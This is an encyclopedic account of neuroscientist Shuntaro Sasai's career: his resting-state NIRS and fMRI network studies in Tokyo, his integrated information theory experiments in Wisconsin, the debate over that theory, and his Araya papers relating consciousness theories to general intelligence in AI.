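# Shuntaro Sasai: career and research, from brain networks to Araya

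## Training in Tokyo: brain networks at rest

Shuntaro Sasai (笹井俊太朗) is a Japanese neuroscientist who studies how regions of the human brain act together and how this relates to consciousness. At the University of Tokyo, he measured slow changes in blood oxygen in the brains of resting people. He then moved to the University of Wisconsin–Madison to work on consciousness. In 2020 he joined Araya, a company in Tokyo, where he is now Chief Research Officer.

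Sasai received his doctorate in 2013 from the Graduate School of Education, according to *Shuntaro Sasai, PhD*, a profile page from his later laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Gentaro Taga's group at the school had been recording young infants' brain activity with light sensors, and Taga is the last-named author on the three Tokyo papers relevant here. *Shuntaro Sasai*, his entry in the Japanese researcher directory researchmap, lists a doctoral fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS), a public research funder, starting in April 2011.

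### Measuring a brain at rest

The Tokyo work relied on two instruments that measure nerve cell activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When part of the brain becomes more active, the surrounding vessels bring in more oxygen than the cells use, so the oxygen level in the local blood rises. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects this change through the magnetic properties of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen slightly distorts a magnetic field, and the scanner's signal rises as fresh blood replaces it. Near-infrared spectroscopy (NIRS) detects the same change with light. Wavelengths of roughly 700 to 900 nanometres pass through skin and bone, and haemoglobin absorbs them differently with and without oxygen, so an emitter and a detector a few centimetres apart on the scalp can track both forms.

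*Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* (Scarapicchia, Brown and colleagues, 2017) compares the two methods. fMRI covers the whole brain, including deep regions, but the person must lie still in a noisy, expensive machine. NIRS is cheap and portable and tolerates some movement, which suits infants, but it reaches only the outer part of the brain and also picks up blood in the scalp. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, is much faster than either, because the blood response they measure takes several seconds.

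In a resting-state recording, the person has no task. In 1995, Bharat Biswal and colleagues found that fMRI signals from separate motor areas rise and fall together at rest, in waves slower than one every ten seconds (0.1 Hz). Neuroscientists call such a statistical dependence between regions functional connectivity. Nerve fibres need not run directly from one region to the other, since a third region, or the heart, could be driving both signals. Regions whose signals fluctuate together form networks that recur from person to person. Three of them matter for Sasai's work: the dorsal attention network, which is involved in attention to the outside world; the default mode network, which is more active when attention turns inward; and the fronto-parietal control network, which seems to regulate the balance between those two.

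Most researchers measured connectivity with a single correlation coefficient for each pair of regions. Sasai's group also used coherence, which gives a separate answer for each frequency f:

Cxy(f) = |Sxy(f)|² / (Sxx(f) · Syy(f))

Here Sxx and Syy are the power of signals x and y at that frequency, and Sxy, the cross-spectrum, measures how strongly they vary together and with what delay. In practice, researchers cut the recording into overlapping segments and average over them. Coherence approaches 1 if the delay between the two rhythms stays the same from segment to segment, because the contributions to Sxy add up, and falls towards 0 if the delay varies, because they cancel. *Characterization and correction of the false-discovery rates in resting state connectivity* (Santosa, Aarabi and colleagues, 2017) describes measures of this kind as more common in EEG research, where particular rhythms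 have names and meanings, than in fMRI.

Suppose the signal from region A is the sum of two fluctuations, one repeating every 50 seconds (0.02 Hz) and another, with three times the power, repeating about every 20 seconds (0.05 Hz). Region B's signal has the same makeup. The 50-second fluctuations in A and B are synchronized, while the 20-second ones are independent. Coherence is then close to 1 at 0.02 Hz and close to 0 at 0.05 Hz. The correlation coefficient combines both frequencies, and it is 0.25 because the shared fluctuation makes up a quarter of each signal's variance. Another pair of regions, weakly coupled to the same degree at both frequencies, would also have a correlation of 0.25, but its coherence would be only about 0.06 at each. If B's slow fluctuation lagged A's by a quarter of a cycle, or 12.5 seconds, the correlation would drop to zero while coherence at 0.02 Hz stayed the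 same.

Sasai, Fumitaka Homae, Hama Watanabe and Taga applied this to light recordings in *Frequency-specific functional connectivity in the brain during resting state revealed by NIRS* (2011). They compared all pairs of sensor positions over widely spaced parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and found that matching regions in the left and right hemispheres fluctuated together. Coherence varied with frequency. For oxygenated haemoglobin, it stood out between some distant regions at 0.01–0.03 Hz and 0.06–0.08 Hz, according to a later summary in *Frequency-specific network topologies in the resting human brain* (Sasai, Homae and colleagues, 2014). Deoxygenated haemoglobin had a different frequency profile.

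In the NIRS recordings, no two positions had signals that moved in opposite directions. This was relevant to a dispute among fMRI researchers. Several groups had reported that activity in the dorsal attention network rises when activity in the default mode network falls, and vice versa. Critics replied that a common cleaning step, which removes the average signal of the whole brain, can create that pattern. The NIRS recordings had not been through that step, but noise in NIRS differs from noise in fMRI, so the comparison could not settle the dispute.

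### Light sensors inside the scanner

It was still unclear whether the sensors were following the networks that fMRI researchers knew. To test this, Sasai, Homae and colleagues (2012) recorded both signals at once in *A NIRS–fMRI study of resting state network*, a collaboration with the National Institute for Physiological Sciences in Okazaki. Twenty-eight healthy adults (15 men and 13 women, aged 22 to 44) lay in a 3-tesla scanner for 20 minutes, awake with their eyes closed. They wore a holder with eight emitters and eight detectors, spaced 3 cm apart, which gave 14 measuring positions, or channels, over the front, sides and back of the head. NIRS took ten readings a second, and the scanner took one image of the brain every two seconds. To find which piece of cortex lay under each channel, the team fixed vitamin tablets to the holder. The tablets show up in a structural scan, and the team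 projected a line from each one down to the brain's surface.

The team first compared each NIRS channel with the fMRI signal near it. They looked for the nearest point where the correlation between the two signals peaked, which lay on average 5.3 mm from the channel's projected position for oxygenated haemoglobin and 5.6 mm for deoxygenated. Cui and colleagues had reported 18 and 21 mm in a similar comparison during mental tasks. The distances are short partly because the search accepted the nearest local peak with a correlation above 0.1, and small local peaks are common in unsmoothed images. The strength of the correlation is a better guide to how well the signals matched. For oxygenated haemoglobin, average correlations at those points ranged from 0.26 at a channel low on the left forehead to 0.55 at the back of the head.

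The team also took the 100 best-matching points within 3 cm of each channel and sorted them by tissue. For oxygenated haemoglobin, 85 to 96 per cent of these points lay in the brain at eleven of the 14 channels. The share fell to 51 per cent over the right lower frontal lobe and 37 per cent over the left. In two participants with especially poor results there, the matching signal came from the temple muscles and the tissue around the eyes. The team left both lower frontal channels out of the network maps.

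To make each map, they correlated the signal from one light channel with the fMRI signal at every point in the brain. The map from a channel at the left back of the head showed the dorsal attention network, the one from a channel on the right forehead showed the fronto-parietal control network, and the one from a channel near the middle of the forehead showed the default mode network. The default mode map included the posterior cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface of the hemispheres, where the light does not reach. The three maps overlapped very little, and all resembled maps that the team made in the usual way, from fMRI signals at published coordinates.

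This is good evidence that a signal from the surface carries the rhythm of a whole network. But the scanner still produced the maps, and the light sensor supplied only the rhythm to look for, so a cap of sensors alone would not recover the deep parts. The maps also show the best-matching tenth of the brain regardless of statistical strength, and the team conceded that some of those points might not pass a significance test.

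The match between the NIRS and fMRI signals could also have come from blood circulating round the body. In 2010 Tong and Frederick had recorded NIRS from the right forehead during fMRI and found that the points with matching signals traced the brain's veins, which fits that explanation. Sasai's team got the same result when they cleaned the fMRI data lightly. They then removed 18 nuisance signals: head movements, fluctuations from white matter, the fluid-filled ventricles and the soft tissue of the face and skull, and the rates of change of all of these. After that, the maps no longer showed the veins but still showed the networks. In 2017 Scarapicchia and colleagues counted just over 100 articles that combined the two methods, and the 2012 study was one of two they cited on resting-state networks.

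### Two bands, two sets of hubs

In 2014 the group extended its study of frequency to the whole brain. The participants match those of 2012 in number, sex and age range, and the scanner settings are the same, so the two papers do not provide independent samples. Sasai and colleagues took the fMRI signal from 87 small regions in the default mode network, the fronto-parietal network and the cingulo-opercular network, which is active in demanding tasks. They computed coherence for all 3,741 pairs of regions in 23 overlapping frequency bands between 0.01 and 0.25 Hz.

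Two frequency bands, 0.01–0.03 Hz (waves lasting about 33 to 100 seconds) and 0.07–0.09 Hz (about 11 to 14 seconds), stood out both within and between networks. The team then repeated the analysis on resting scans of 96 people from the public 1000 Functional Connectomes Project and found the same two bands, so the bands are unlikely to be specific to one scanner or group of volunteers.

For each band they next built a network in the mathematical sense, with regions as nodes and the strongest coherences as links. They kept the same proportion of links in both bands, trying five values from 5 to 25 per cent, because a network with more links looks better connected whatever its layout. Two numbers then described each person's network. One was modularity, a measure of how cleanly the nodes fall into communities:

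Q = Σu [euu − (Σv euv)²]

The term euv is the fraction of all links that join community u to community v. Q sums over communities the share of links inside each one minus the share expected if links were placed without regard to community. High modularity therefore means that relatively few links run between communities. The other number was global efficiency, the average of 1/d over all pairs of nodes, where d is the smallest number of links on a path between the two nodes. It is high when any region can be reached from any other in a few steps.

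Modularity was higher in the slower band at all five settings, meaning that its communities were more sharply separated, while efficiency did not differ between the bands. The communities were much the same in both bands, with three groups corresponding roughly to the three known networks. The similarity between the two bands' groupings was 0.59, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

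The hubs differed more between the two bands. The team defined a hub as a region at least one standard deviation above average both in its number of links and in a measure of influence that gives extra weight to links with other influential regions. Each band had seven hubs, only one of which appeared in both. The other six in the slower band clustered at the front of the brain near the midline, around the anterior cingulate cortex, and all belonged to the community resembling the cingulo-opercular network. The other six in the faster band lay in the thalamus, deep in the brain, and in the precuneus and cuneus, towards the back, and were spread across all three communities. When the team analysed the usual wide band, 0.01–0.10 Hz, as a whole, they found a mix of hubs at the front, at the back and in the thalamus. A researcher who analysed only the wide band could not tell that it combined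 two different layouts.

All the hubs had links reaching across communities, and in both bands they had more links among themselves than expected by chance. The team suggested that exchange between networks runs through one frontal centre at slow timescales, and happens more directly, from many places, at faster ones. They called this speculative because participants did no task in the scanner that could serve as a comparison. The evidence for the hubs is also weaker than the evidence for modularity. The difference in modularity came from a statistical comparison across participants, whereas the lists of hubs came from one group network per band at a single setting, 25 per cent. The check on 96 people concerned the two frequency bands, not the hubs.

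### Heartbeat, breathing and scalp

All of this assumes that slow waves in the blood reflect slow waves in nerve cell activity. Blood also pulses with the heart, at about 1 Hz, and with breathing, at 0.2 to 0.3 Hz, and blood pressure has slow oscillations called Mayer waves, around 0.1 Hz. Heartbeat and breathing are well above the bands that interested Sasai, but slow sampling can make them appear closer. A scanner that takes an image every two seconds cannot represent anything above 0.25 Hz, and faster rhythms show up in its data at false, lower frequencies, an effect called aliasing. A heart beating 65 times a minute, or about 1.08 Hz, would appear at 0.08 Hz, in the middle of the faster band.

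The simultaneous light recordings let the team test for aliasing. At ten readings a second, NIRS captures heartbeat and breathing at their true frequencies, and both appeared as separate peaks, near 1 and 0.3 Hz. The two slow bands were still there, which rules out aliasing as the explanation, at least for the three channels that lay over the networks in question. The test does not rule out disturbances that really are slow. The 2014 paper lists several between 0.01 and 0.10 Hz: drifts in heart rate and breathing rate, blood pressure, and the spontaneous widening and narrowing of blood vessels. Removing them thoroughly can also remove some brain activity, because heart rate varies with emotional arousal.

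Other NIRS researchers soon had the same worry. In *Determination of Dominant Frequency of Resting-State Brain Interaction within One Functional System*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2012) agreed that resting connectivity depends on frequency, but warned that noise common to the whole head can create false connectivity at frequencies unrelated to nerve cell activity. Santosa and colleagues measured a related problem in 2017. They correlated NIRS recordings of different people made on different days, which cannot have any real connection, and standard methods still produced false discovery rates of 70 to 85 per cent. Because the blood signal changes slowly, readings taken a second apart are nearly identical, and a test that counts each as independent evidence greatly overstates the significance of a correlation. Their remedy is to predict each reading from the ones before it, subtract the prediction,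 and correlate what remains, giving less weight to the sudden jumps that head movements cause.

That criticism applies less to Sasai's main results. The 2012 map comparisons and the 2014 modularity test treated each participant as one observation, so slow signals could not inflate the count. But a test across participants cannot rule out an effect that occurs in everyone, such as a wave of blood pressure passing through the scalp. Paranawithana, Mao and colleagues (2022) measured how much such signals matter in *Reducing false discoveries in resting-state functional connectivity using short channel correction*. They recorded ten resting adults for 45 minutes with ordinary channels of about 30 mm and extra ones of 8 mm, too short for the light to reach the brain, and subtracted the short-channel signal from the long channels. Coherence in oxygenated haemoglobin fell significantly where the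 resting-state range overlaps with Mayer waves. The correction also made matching regions of the two hemispheres easier to distinguish from pairs with no known direct link.

The holder that Sasai's team used had no short channels, and the faster band lies within the range of Mayer waves, so some of the coherence they saw with NIRS in that band probably came from the scalp. The slower band lies below that range. The fMRI results are more reliable in both bands because the scanner can separate brain from scalp, although a pressure wave can also travel through the brain's vessels.

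*Detection of resting state functional connectivity* (2016) describes a NIRS analysis that reduces the contribution of tissue outside the brain and still detects the familiar resting-state networks. Kotsogiannis, Raible and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating seed-based and independent component analysis approaches for resting-state functional connectivity mapping* that the best way to do such an analysis "remains unclear".

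### Hubs in layers, and brains at work

Sasai returned to the role of frequency in brain networks twice after leaving Tokyo. In 2016 he shared first authorship of *Mapping multiplex hubs in human functional brain networks* with Manlio De Domenico, a physicist who studies networks. Alex Arenas was their co-author. A multiplex network has one set of nodes and several layers of links between them. This structure suits a problem the 2014 paper left unresolved, because with one layer for each frequency band, researchers can identify regions that are central across all the bands without averaging the bands or listing each band's hubs separately.

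The other gap was the absence of any task, and there were signs that this mattered. In *Oscillatory motor network activity during rest and movement*, Bajaj, Drake and colleagues had used NIRS to find that coherence between motor areas peaked at 0.01–0.04 Hz at rest and at 0.04–0.08 Hz when people moved their fingers. In 2021 Sasai, with Taga, the Okazaki physiologist Norihiro Sadato and others, published *Frequency-specific task modulation of human brain functional networks*, a study of how tasks change these networks in each frequency band. They used fast fMRI, which shortens the interval between images. Taking an image every half-second instead of every two seconds, for instance, would raise the highest frequency that the scanner can represent from 0.25 to 1 Hz, enough to show ordinary breathing at its true rate rather than as a slower signal.

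## Wisconsin: experiments on consciousness

In late 2013 Sasai moved from Tokyo to the University of Wisconsin–Madison to join the group of Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist. Tononi had spent about a decade developing a mathematical theory of consciousness, and in much of his work there Sasai searched brain recordings for signs of what the theory describes.

### Between Madison and Osaka

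researchmap divides the years between Tokyo and Araya into three posts: October 2013 to April 2016, April 2016 to September 2018, and October 2018 to November 2020. It does not name the institutions, but other records place the first post in Madison. The Org, a directory of company staff, has Sasai starting there as a research associate in 2013. A six-month exchange grant from the Nakayama Foundation for Human Science began that October, and an overseas fellowship from JSPS followed, from April 2014 to April 2016.

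The second post probably spanned both countries. UW-Madison's press release *Your brain while driving* (December 2016) calls Sasai a research associate in the psychiatry department. In March 2017 he spoke at CiNet, a brain research centre in Osaka, and the notice for the talk, *Can a healthy brain behave as if it were a ‘split-brain’?*, still gives Wisconsin as his affiliation. The next month he took up a JSPS fellowship for young scientists, which ran until September 2018. By then he also had a position in Japan. *Elucidating the mechanisms of split-brain by the information-theoretic analysis of brain activity*, an entry in KAKEN, the Japanese database of public research grants, lists him as a cooperating researcher at CiNet and a co-investigator on a project that Masafumi Oizumi of the University of Tokyo led from April 2018.

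These records don't list an employer for the third post. While working at Araya, Sasai has also been an honorary fellow in the psychiatry department at Madison.

### Integrated information theory

Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) derives what a physical system must be like to be conscious from five axioms, which are properties that Tononi and Koch (2015) take every experience to have. Two of the requirements matter for Sasai's experiments. The system must be differentiated, meaning that it can be in many distinct states, and integrated, meaning that the whole has effects that its parts would not have separately. According to IIT, a camera sensor with a million light detectors has no experience of the picture. The sensor is highly differentiated, but no detector affects any other, so cutting the chip in half would not change how either half responds.

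Two units that are each either on or off are enough to show how integration can be measured. Suppose each unit copies its own state at every step. Anyone who knows the state of unit A can predict what A will do next, and the same goes for B, so looking at the pair together adds nothing. Now suppose each unit copies the other. A's own state is no help in predicting A, but the two states together predict both units perfectly. A simple measure of integration is the information that the whole gives about its own next state, minus what the parts give about theirs:

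Φ ≈ I(Xₜ ; Xₜ₊₁) − Σk I(Mk,ₜ ; Mk,ₜ₊₁)

Here X is the whole system, the Mk are its parts, and I is the information, in bits, that one state gives about another. If all four starting states are equally likely, the first pair scores 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 and the second scores 2 − 0 = 2.

The theory's own quantity is far harder to compute. *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2023) sets out the calculation. For each group of units within the system, one must work out how much the group constrains its causes, and how much it constrains its effects, beyond what its parts do. The smaller of the two values is used, and finding each requires a search over all possible partitions. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways just to divide n units in two, which is 511 for ten units and about 8 × 10²⁵ for the 87 regions in Sasai's 2014 network study. The calculation also needs the probability of every next state given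 every present one, and nobody can put a human brain into each of its possible states to measure these probabilities.

The calculation is already difficult at around ten nodes, according to a 2017 report to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) on a project run by Ryota Kanai, the neuroscientist who founded Araya. Kanai, Oizumi and Jun Kitazono sped up the search by assuming that the quantity has a convenient mathematical property, submodularity. KAKEN records show that Oizumi had devised a practical substitute for the original measure in an earlier project and applied it to recordings from 128 electrodes on a monkey's brain. Experimenters who work with people also use substitutes, but they cannot check how closely these track the real quantity in a brain because nobody knows its value there.

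### Chaplin and television noise

The first Wisconsin study was *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation* (Boly, Sasai and colleagues, 2015). It started from the observation that a detuned television always looks the same, although each frame of noise differs from the last as much as two frames of a film do. If brain activity follows experience, it should vary more during a film than during noise. Melanie Boly, a neurologist, led the study. Sasai was second of seven authors, and he and Boly wrote some of the analysis code.

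Six people each watched four minutes of Charlie Chaplin's *City Lights* 30 times in an fMRI scanner. They also watched two altered versions 30 times each, one with the film cut into four-second pieces and shuffled, the other with the pixels of every frame scrambled into noise. Scanning took about seven hours per person. For each moment of the clip, the team tested which points in the brain responded consistently across the 30 showings and recorded the results in a table of ones and zeros. They then computed the table's Lempel–Ziv complexity, which measures how poorly it compresses, so a repetitive table scores low.

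With each person's highest score set to 1, the averages were 0.995 for the film, 0.819 for the shuffled film and 0.593 for the noise. All six people scored lowest for the noise. One person scored slightly higher for the shuffled film than for the original.

Noise also activated less of the brain. In a separate test of overall activation, 104 points passed the statistical threshold for noise, compared with 907 for the film and 947 for the shuffled film. A table with few ones is easier to compress, so part of the gap between film and noise could come from a weaker response rather than a less varied one. The comparison between the film and its shuffled version is less affected by this problem, because no point differed significantly in overall activation, yet complexity was still lower for the shuffled version. But a shuffled film is harder to follow, so people may have paid less attention to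 it.

*EEG Differentiation Analysis and Stimulus Set Meaningfulness*, a 2017 follow-up, again found more differentiated responses to meaningful images than to meaningless ones, in individuals as well as in the group.

### Driving with the radio on

Sasai's best-known paper from these years, *Functional split brain in a driving/listening paradigm*, was about integration. Sasai, Boly, Armand Mensen and Tononi studied people doing two things at once. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016, with Sasai as first author.

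Thirteen healthy men aged 22 to 34 drove in a simulator inside an fMRI scanner. While driving, they listened to directions from a satellite navigation voice in the integrated task and to a radio show unrelated to the driving in the split task. According to *Neural Correlates of Simulated Driving While Performing a Secondary Task*, a review of such experiments, the men drove about equally well in both tasks.

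The team identified one network of regions active in driving and another active in listening, and estimated the integration between them in two ways. The first was a form of functional connectivity. Ordinary functional connectivity compares the average signals of two regions, but this version measured whether a shift in the pattern across many small points in one network tended to accompany a shift in the other network's pattern. This connectivity was lower in the split task.

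The second measure, integrated information, follows the same logic as the two-unit example. It is how much better the team could predict the activity of the two networks jointly than by treating each network as independent. It was high with the navigation voice and zero with the radio show. According to UW-Madison, the two networks were also more integrated when the men were doing nothing than when they drove with the radio on. Differences among the men in how much their integration changed between the tasks predicted how well they drove, although 13 people is a small sample for comparing individuals.

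The navigation voice gives instructions shortly before turns, so activity in the listening network would help to predict activity in the driving network whatever route the message took through the brain. But some coupling remained at rest, with no instructions or turns, which suggests that the timing of the instructions is not its only source. The radio task seems to have removed this remaining coupling. However, breathing and blood pressure may account for some of the coupling at rest, and fMRI is too slow for a value of zero to rule out faster exchanges between the networks.

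### Two streams of processing or two of experience

Tononi offered three interpretations in the press release. The driver could have one stream of consciousness, focused mostly on the radio. The driving could be unconscious, as if on autopilot. Or the stream could split in two, as some researchers believe happens after surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, to treat epilepsy.

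IIT allows for the third possibility. In his 2004 paper *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi simulated a network of 16 elements in two connected halves. The network formed a single system with 72 bits of integrated information. Cutting the links between the halves split it into two systems of eight elements, each with a lower value. If the driving and listening networks really stopped affecting each other, they could also count as two separate systems under the theory.

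But the drivers' fibres were intact, and in IIT consciousness depends on how parts of the brain would affect one another, including parts that are silent. Two people who say nothing on an open telephone line behave independently, yet a word from one would still reach the other. The fMRI analysis could only detect whether the networks were influencing each other during the drive. To find out whether they could influence each other, an experimenter would have to disturb one network, for example with a magnetic pulse, and look for an effect in the other.

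Neuroskeptic, in *Do We All Have Split Brains?*, raised a different objection, that experiences of driving may not arise in the driving network. If some other region combines the output of both networks, a driver could have a single unified experience while the two networks ran separately. Asking drivers would not establish whether they had one stream of experience or two, because only one stream might control speech, and a driver who remembers nothing of the road may have seen it and forgotten.

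Even surgically cutting the connection between the hemispheres may not divide experience. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients for *Split brain*. Whether they answered with either hand or in words, the patients could report the presence, position and identity of objects anywhere in view, well above chance. This held on trials where they were confident, and the researchers took confidence as a sign of conscious sight. They concluded that the operation had split perception without creating two conscious perceivers. According to a post on OUPblog, such findings count against two leading theories that predict a separate conscious agent in each disconnected part. Christof Koch, who has long worked with Tononi, instead presents the patient evidence as support for IIT in a symposium abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. Another abstract from the same meeting reports that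 the hemispheres can remain fully integrated when less than a centimetre of the fibres survives. If so few fibres are enough, a healthy driver, who has all of them, is unlikely to have two minds.

The 2016 study is therefore good evidence for two streams of processing that are largely separate over several seconds. It is not direct evidence of two streams of experience, which Sasai and colleagues raised only as a possibility.

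### From correlation to cause

The fMRI studies only recorded brain activity, but a mouse study from the same department interfered with it. Sakiko Honjoh led the study, and Sasai was second of six authors. *Regulation of cortical activity and arousal by the matrix cells* (Honjoh, Sasai and colleagues, 2018) examined the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Its core cells each send fibres to a specific cortical area, whereas its matrix cells spread theirs widely. The team wanted to know whether matrix cells in one part of the thalamus, the ventromedial nucleus, wake the cortex up.

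In ten mice, these cells fired strongly during waking and REM sleep, the stage associated with vivid dreams, and weakly in the rest of sleep. On average, they became more active about 16 seconds before a mouse woke, compared with 7 seconds for cells in the motor cortex. The team then genetically modified the cells to respond to light and switched them on with a laser. The four mice in this test woke from non-REM sleep within ten seconds in more than 80 per cent of trials, but the same light did not wake them from REM sleep. With a longer-acting version of this technique, five seconds of light kept mice awake for minutes. Stimulating core cells in a neighbouring nucleus woke none of the mice, and suppressing the matrix cells shortened the mice's time awake.

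This is much stronger causal evidence than the scanner studies could provide, but it addresses a different question. It identifies cells that can produce arousal, which is not the same as experience, since people dream while asleep. It is linked to IIT only indirectly, because cells that reach most of the cortex at once are well placed to help its areas interact.

Sasai returned to the study of frequency in 2020 with *A general spectral decomposition of causal influences applied to integrated information*. He was the second of four authors, after Dror Cohen and alongside Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Oizumi. Researchers often estimate the influence of one signal on another by measuring how much the past of the first improves predictions of the second, and the paper uses "causal" in this predictive sense. Such estimates usually give one number covering all frequencies. The 2020 method divides the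 influence among frequencies, much as coherence does for correlation, and the paper applies it to integrated information.

The paper came out of Oizumi's split-brain grant. The KAKEN database also lists recordings from monkeys and an algorithm that finds the group of regions with the most integrated information among the project's results. The algorithm would let researchers judge from brain activity whether a network has split.

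### The dispute over the theory

Probably the most serious objection to IIT is the "unfolding argument", which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. A network with feedback loops that runs for a limited time can be replaced by a larger network in which signals only move forward and which gives the same output for every input. According to IIT, the larger network is not conscious, whatever it does. But experimenters learn about a subject's experience from what the subject says or does, which would be the same for both networks, so no such experiment could show that one was conscious and the other was not. Doerig and colleagues concluded that theories of this kind are either false or cannot be tested scientifically.

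Tsuchiya, Sasai's co-author on the 2020 paper, and others replied that the objection rests on the assumption that only inputs and outputs matter. They said neuroscientists can also look inside a system, and can test the theory in humans, whose reports they have reason to trust, before extending it to other cases. This is a fair defence of experiments on people, but it is less help with machines, because nobody has trusted reports from them to start with and any conclusion about them depends entirely on the theory's axioms.

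In September 2023, 124 researchers, including Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux, signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. News reports had presented IIT as a leading theory after early results from a large experiment that tested it against a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The signatories objected that the experiment had tested side predictions, not the theory's core. They also pointed out that the core has implications such as that an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious, perhaps more so than a person. Tononi had already accepted that implication in 2014, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a similar case.

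The argument moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, where the critics repeated that the theory's central claims cannot be tested. Tononi, Boly and colleagues answered that the attack came from researchers who assume that consciousness is a kind of computation, and that IIT makes predictions and has led to useful measurements. Their main example is the perturbational complexity index. A magnetic pulse disturbs the brain, electrodes record the response, and the index measures how hard the response is to compress, much as in the Chaplin study. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* (Boly, 2026) describes the index as moving toward clinical use. It can help doctors detect consciousness in patients who do not respond, but this does not show that IIT is right, because the index would work equally well if complex brain activity merely accompanied consciousness.

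The full results of the large experiment, which had 256 participants, appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. IIT's supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as a person saw an image, but the recordings did not show this. Some of their other predictions held up, and the rival theory also failed some tests. So parts of IIT can fail a test, which weakens the charge that it is pseudoscience. The claim that consciousness is integrated information remains untested. Sasai's 2022 paper on machines, written with colleagues at Araya, leaves the theory out.

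## Araya: consciousness and general intelligence in machines

Araya is a Tokyo company that combines neuroscience with artificial intelligence (AI). Its founder, Ryota Kanai, earned a doctorate at Utrecht University for work on human vision and taught cognitive neuroscience at the University of Sussex. He has worked full time at Araya since 2015, according to *Ryota Kanai*, a profile by the Geneva science foundation GESDA. Kanai's slides on building a "contactless" society, *レジリエントな非接触社会実現に向けて*, list drones that inspect dangerous places and self-driving construction machines among the commercial projects, and artificial consciousness and general AI under research. *Creating Artificial Consciousness*, Bright's interview with Kanai, gives Kanai's goal as building a conscious machine, with integrated information as one of the tools.

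Sasai seems to have joined Araya in November 2020, the start date of his oldest current post on researchmap. According to his profile there, he tests IIT in humans, monkeys and mice. But the two papers on machines that he co-wrote in 2022 are based on other theories. Arthur Juliani, who worked at Araya and then at Microsoft Research, was first author on both, and Kanai was a co-author. Kai Arulkumaran, an Araya researcher who works on AI systems that learn from rewards, also co-wrote the longer paper. Moonshot, a Japanese government research programme in which Kanai is a project manager, funded both papers.

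### What the paper means by consciousness and intelligence

In films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina*, aware machines are also clever enough to outwit people. In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) asked whether there is any reason for awareness and intelligence to go together.

They started from philosopher Ned Block's 1995 distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as the taste of coffee. Access consciousness is information that a subject can use for reasoning, report and action. The paper's argument covers only access consciousness. To explain why, they use David Chalmers's thought experiment about "zombies", beings that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. If such beings are possible, intelligent behaviour does not require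 experience. It is much harder to imagine a being that behaves like a person but cannot retain and use information.

This is a reasonable way to limit the subject, but it does not show that experience has no function in people, who may well rely on it. The authors also acknowledge that some proponents of the theories they discuss reject Block's distinction.

They adopted the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which can be put as how fast a system acquires a new skill, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. The Go programs that beat human champions do badly on this measure because engineers designed them for the game and they needed enormous amounts of practice.

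The ratio is hard to apply because it is not obvious how to weigh built-in structure against experience. For example, children learn language much faster than chimpanzees learn signs, but children may be born with a disposition for it.

### Three theories of what consciousness does

The paper takes three theories that give consciousness a job and asks how each job would help a system learn new skills.

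According to global workspace theory, IIT's rival in the 256-person experiment, information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it from a shared space of limited capacity to specialized modules that otherwise work mostly separately. This lets the brain combine information from different modules and keep it in mind while solving a problem. The closest match in AI was the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Attention sets how much each piece of the input influences the processing of the others.

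Information generation theory, which Kanai and colleagues proposed in 2019, holds that people are conscious only of what an internal model in the brain generates, never of raw input from the senses. The senses guide this model when people are awake, and it runs without them in dreams. Part of the evidence comes from a patient with brain damage who could not report seeing a slot but could still post a card through it at the right angle. The patient failed when experimenters removed the slot from view first. On Kanai's account, the patient could act on input as it arrived but could not generate a lasting picture of it. A brain that can generate such pictures can also simulate events that have not happened. Some AI systems already did something similar, learning a model that predicts the results of their actions, and they needed far less practice than systems without one.

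Attention schema theory, developed by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and that awareness is the content of that model. When a person looks at an apple, attention supplies information about the apple, and the model adds that the person is looking at it. The model lets the brain redirect its attention when circumstances change. Of the theories Sasai and his co-authors considered, this one had the weakest match with AI. They pointed to meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it learns the next one faster, but conceded that the theory's idea of self-awareness "is not clearly mechanistically defined".

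### Mental time travel

To combine the three, the paper proposes that AI researchers aim for mental time travel, the psychologist Endel Tulving's term for the ability to project oneself into a past or future event and take part in it. The paper places this above two simpler abilities, replay and preplay.

A robot that delivers parcels in an office building can illustrate the differences between replay, preplay and mental time travel. In replay, the robot runs through yesterday's trip to the third floor again and learns more from it. In preplay, it is at the lift with a parcel and simulates taking the stairs instead. It has never tried that route, but it knows the building and the delivery is its current task. With mental time travel, it could simulate delivering blood samples in a hospital it has never entered, long before anyone gave it that job. It would also have to represent the scene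 as imagined, and itself as the one acting in it.

Rats show signs of the first two. Some cells in the hippocampus are each active when the rat is in a particular place. These cells also fire in sequence, tracing a path the rat has taken or may take next, at least about ten times faster than the rat runs. Great apes may go further. In a 2008 experiment, they passed up a smaller, immediate reward for a tool they would need up to an hour later. But the experimenters had already taught them what the tool was for, so the apes may have learned to associate it with the reward without imagining the future. Many AI systems in 2022 used replay, and the best had a form of preplay, but the paper found none capable of mental time travel.

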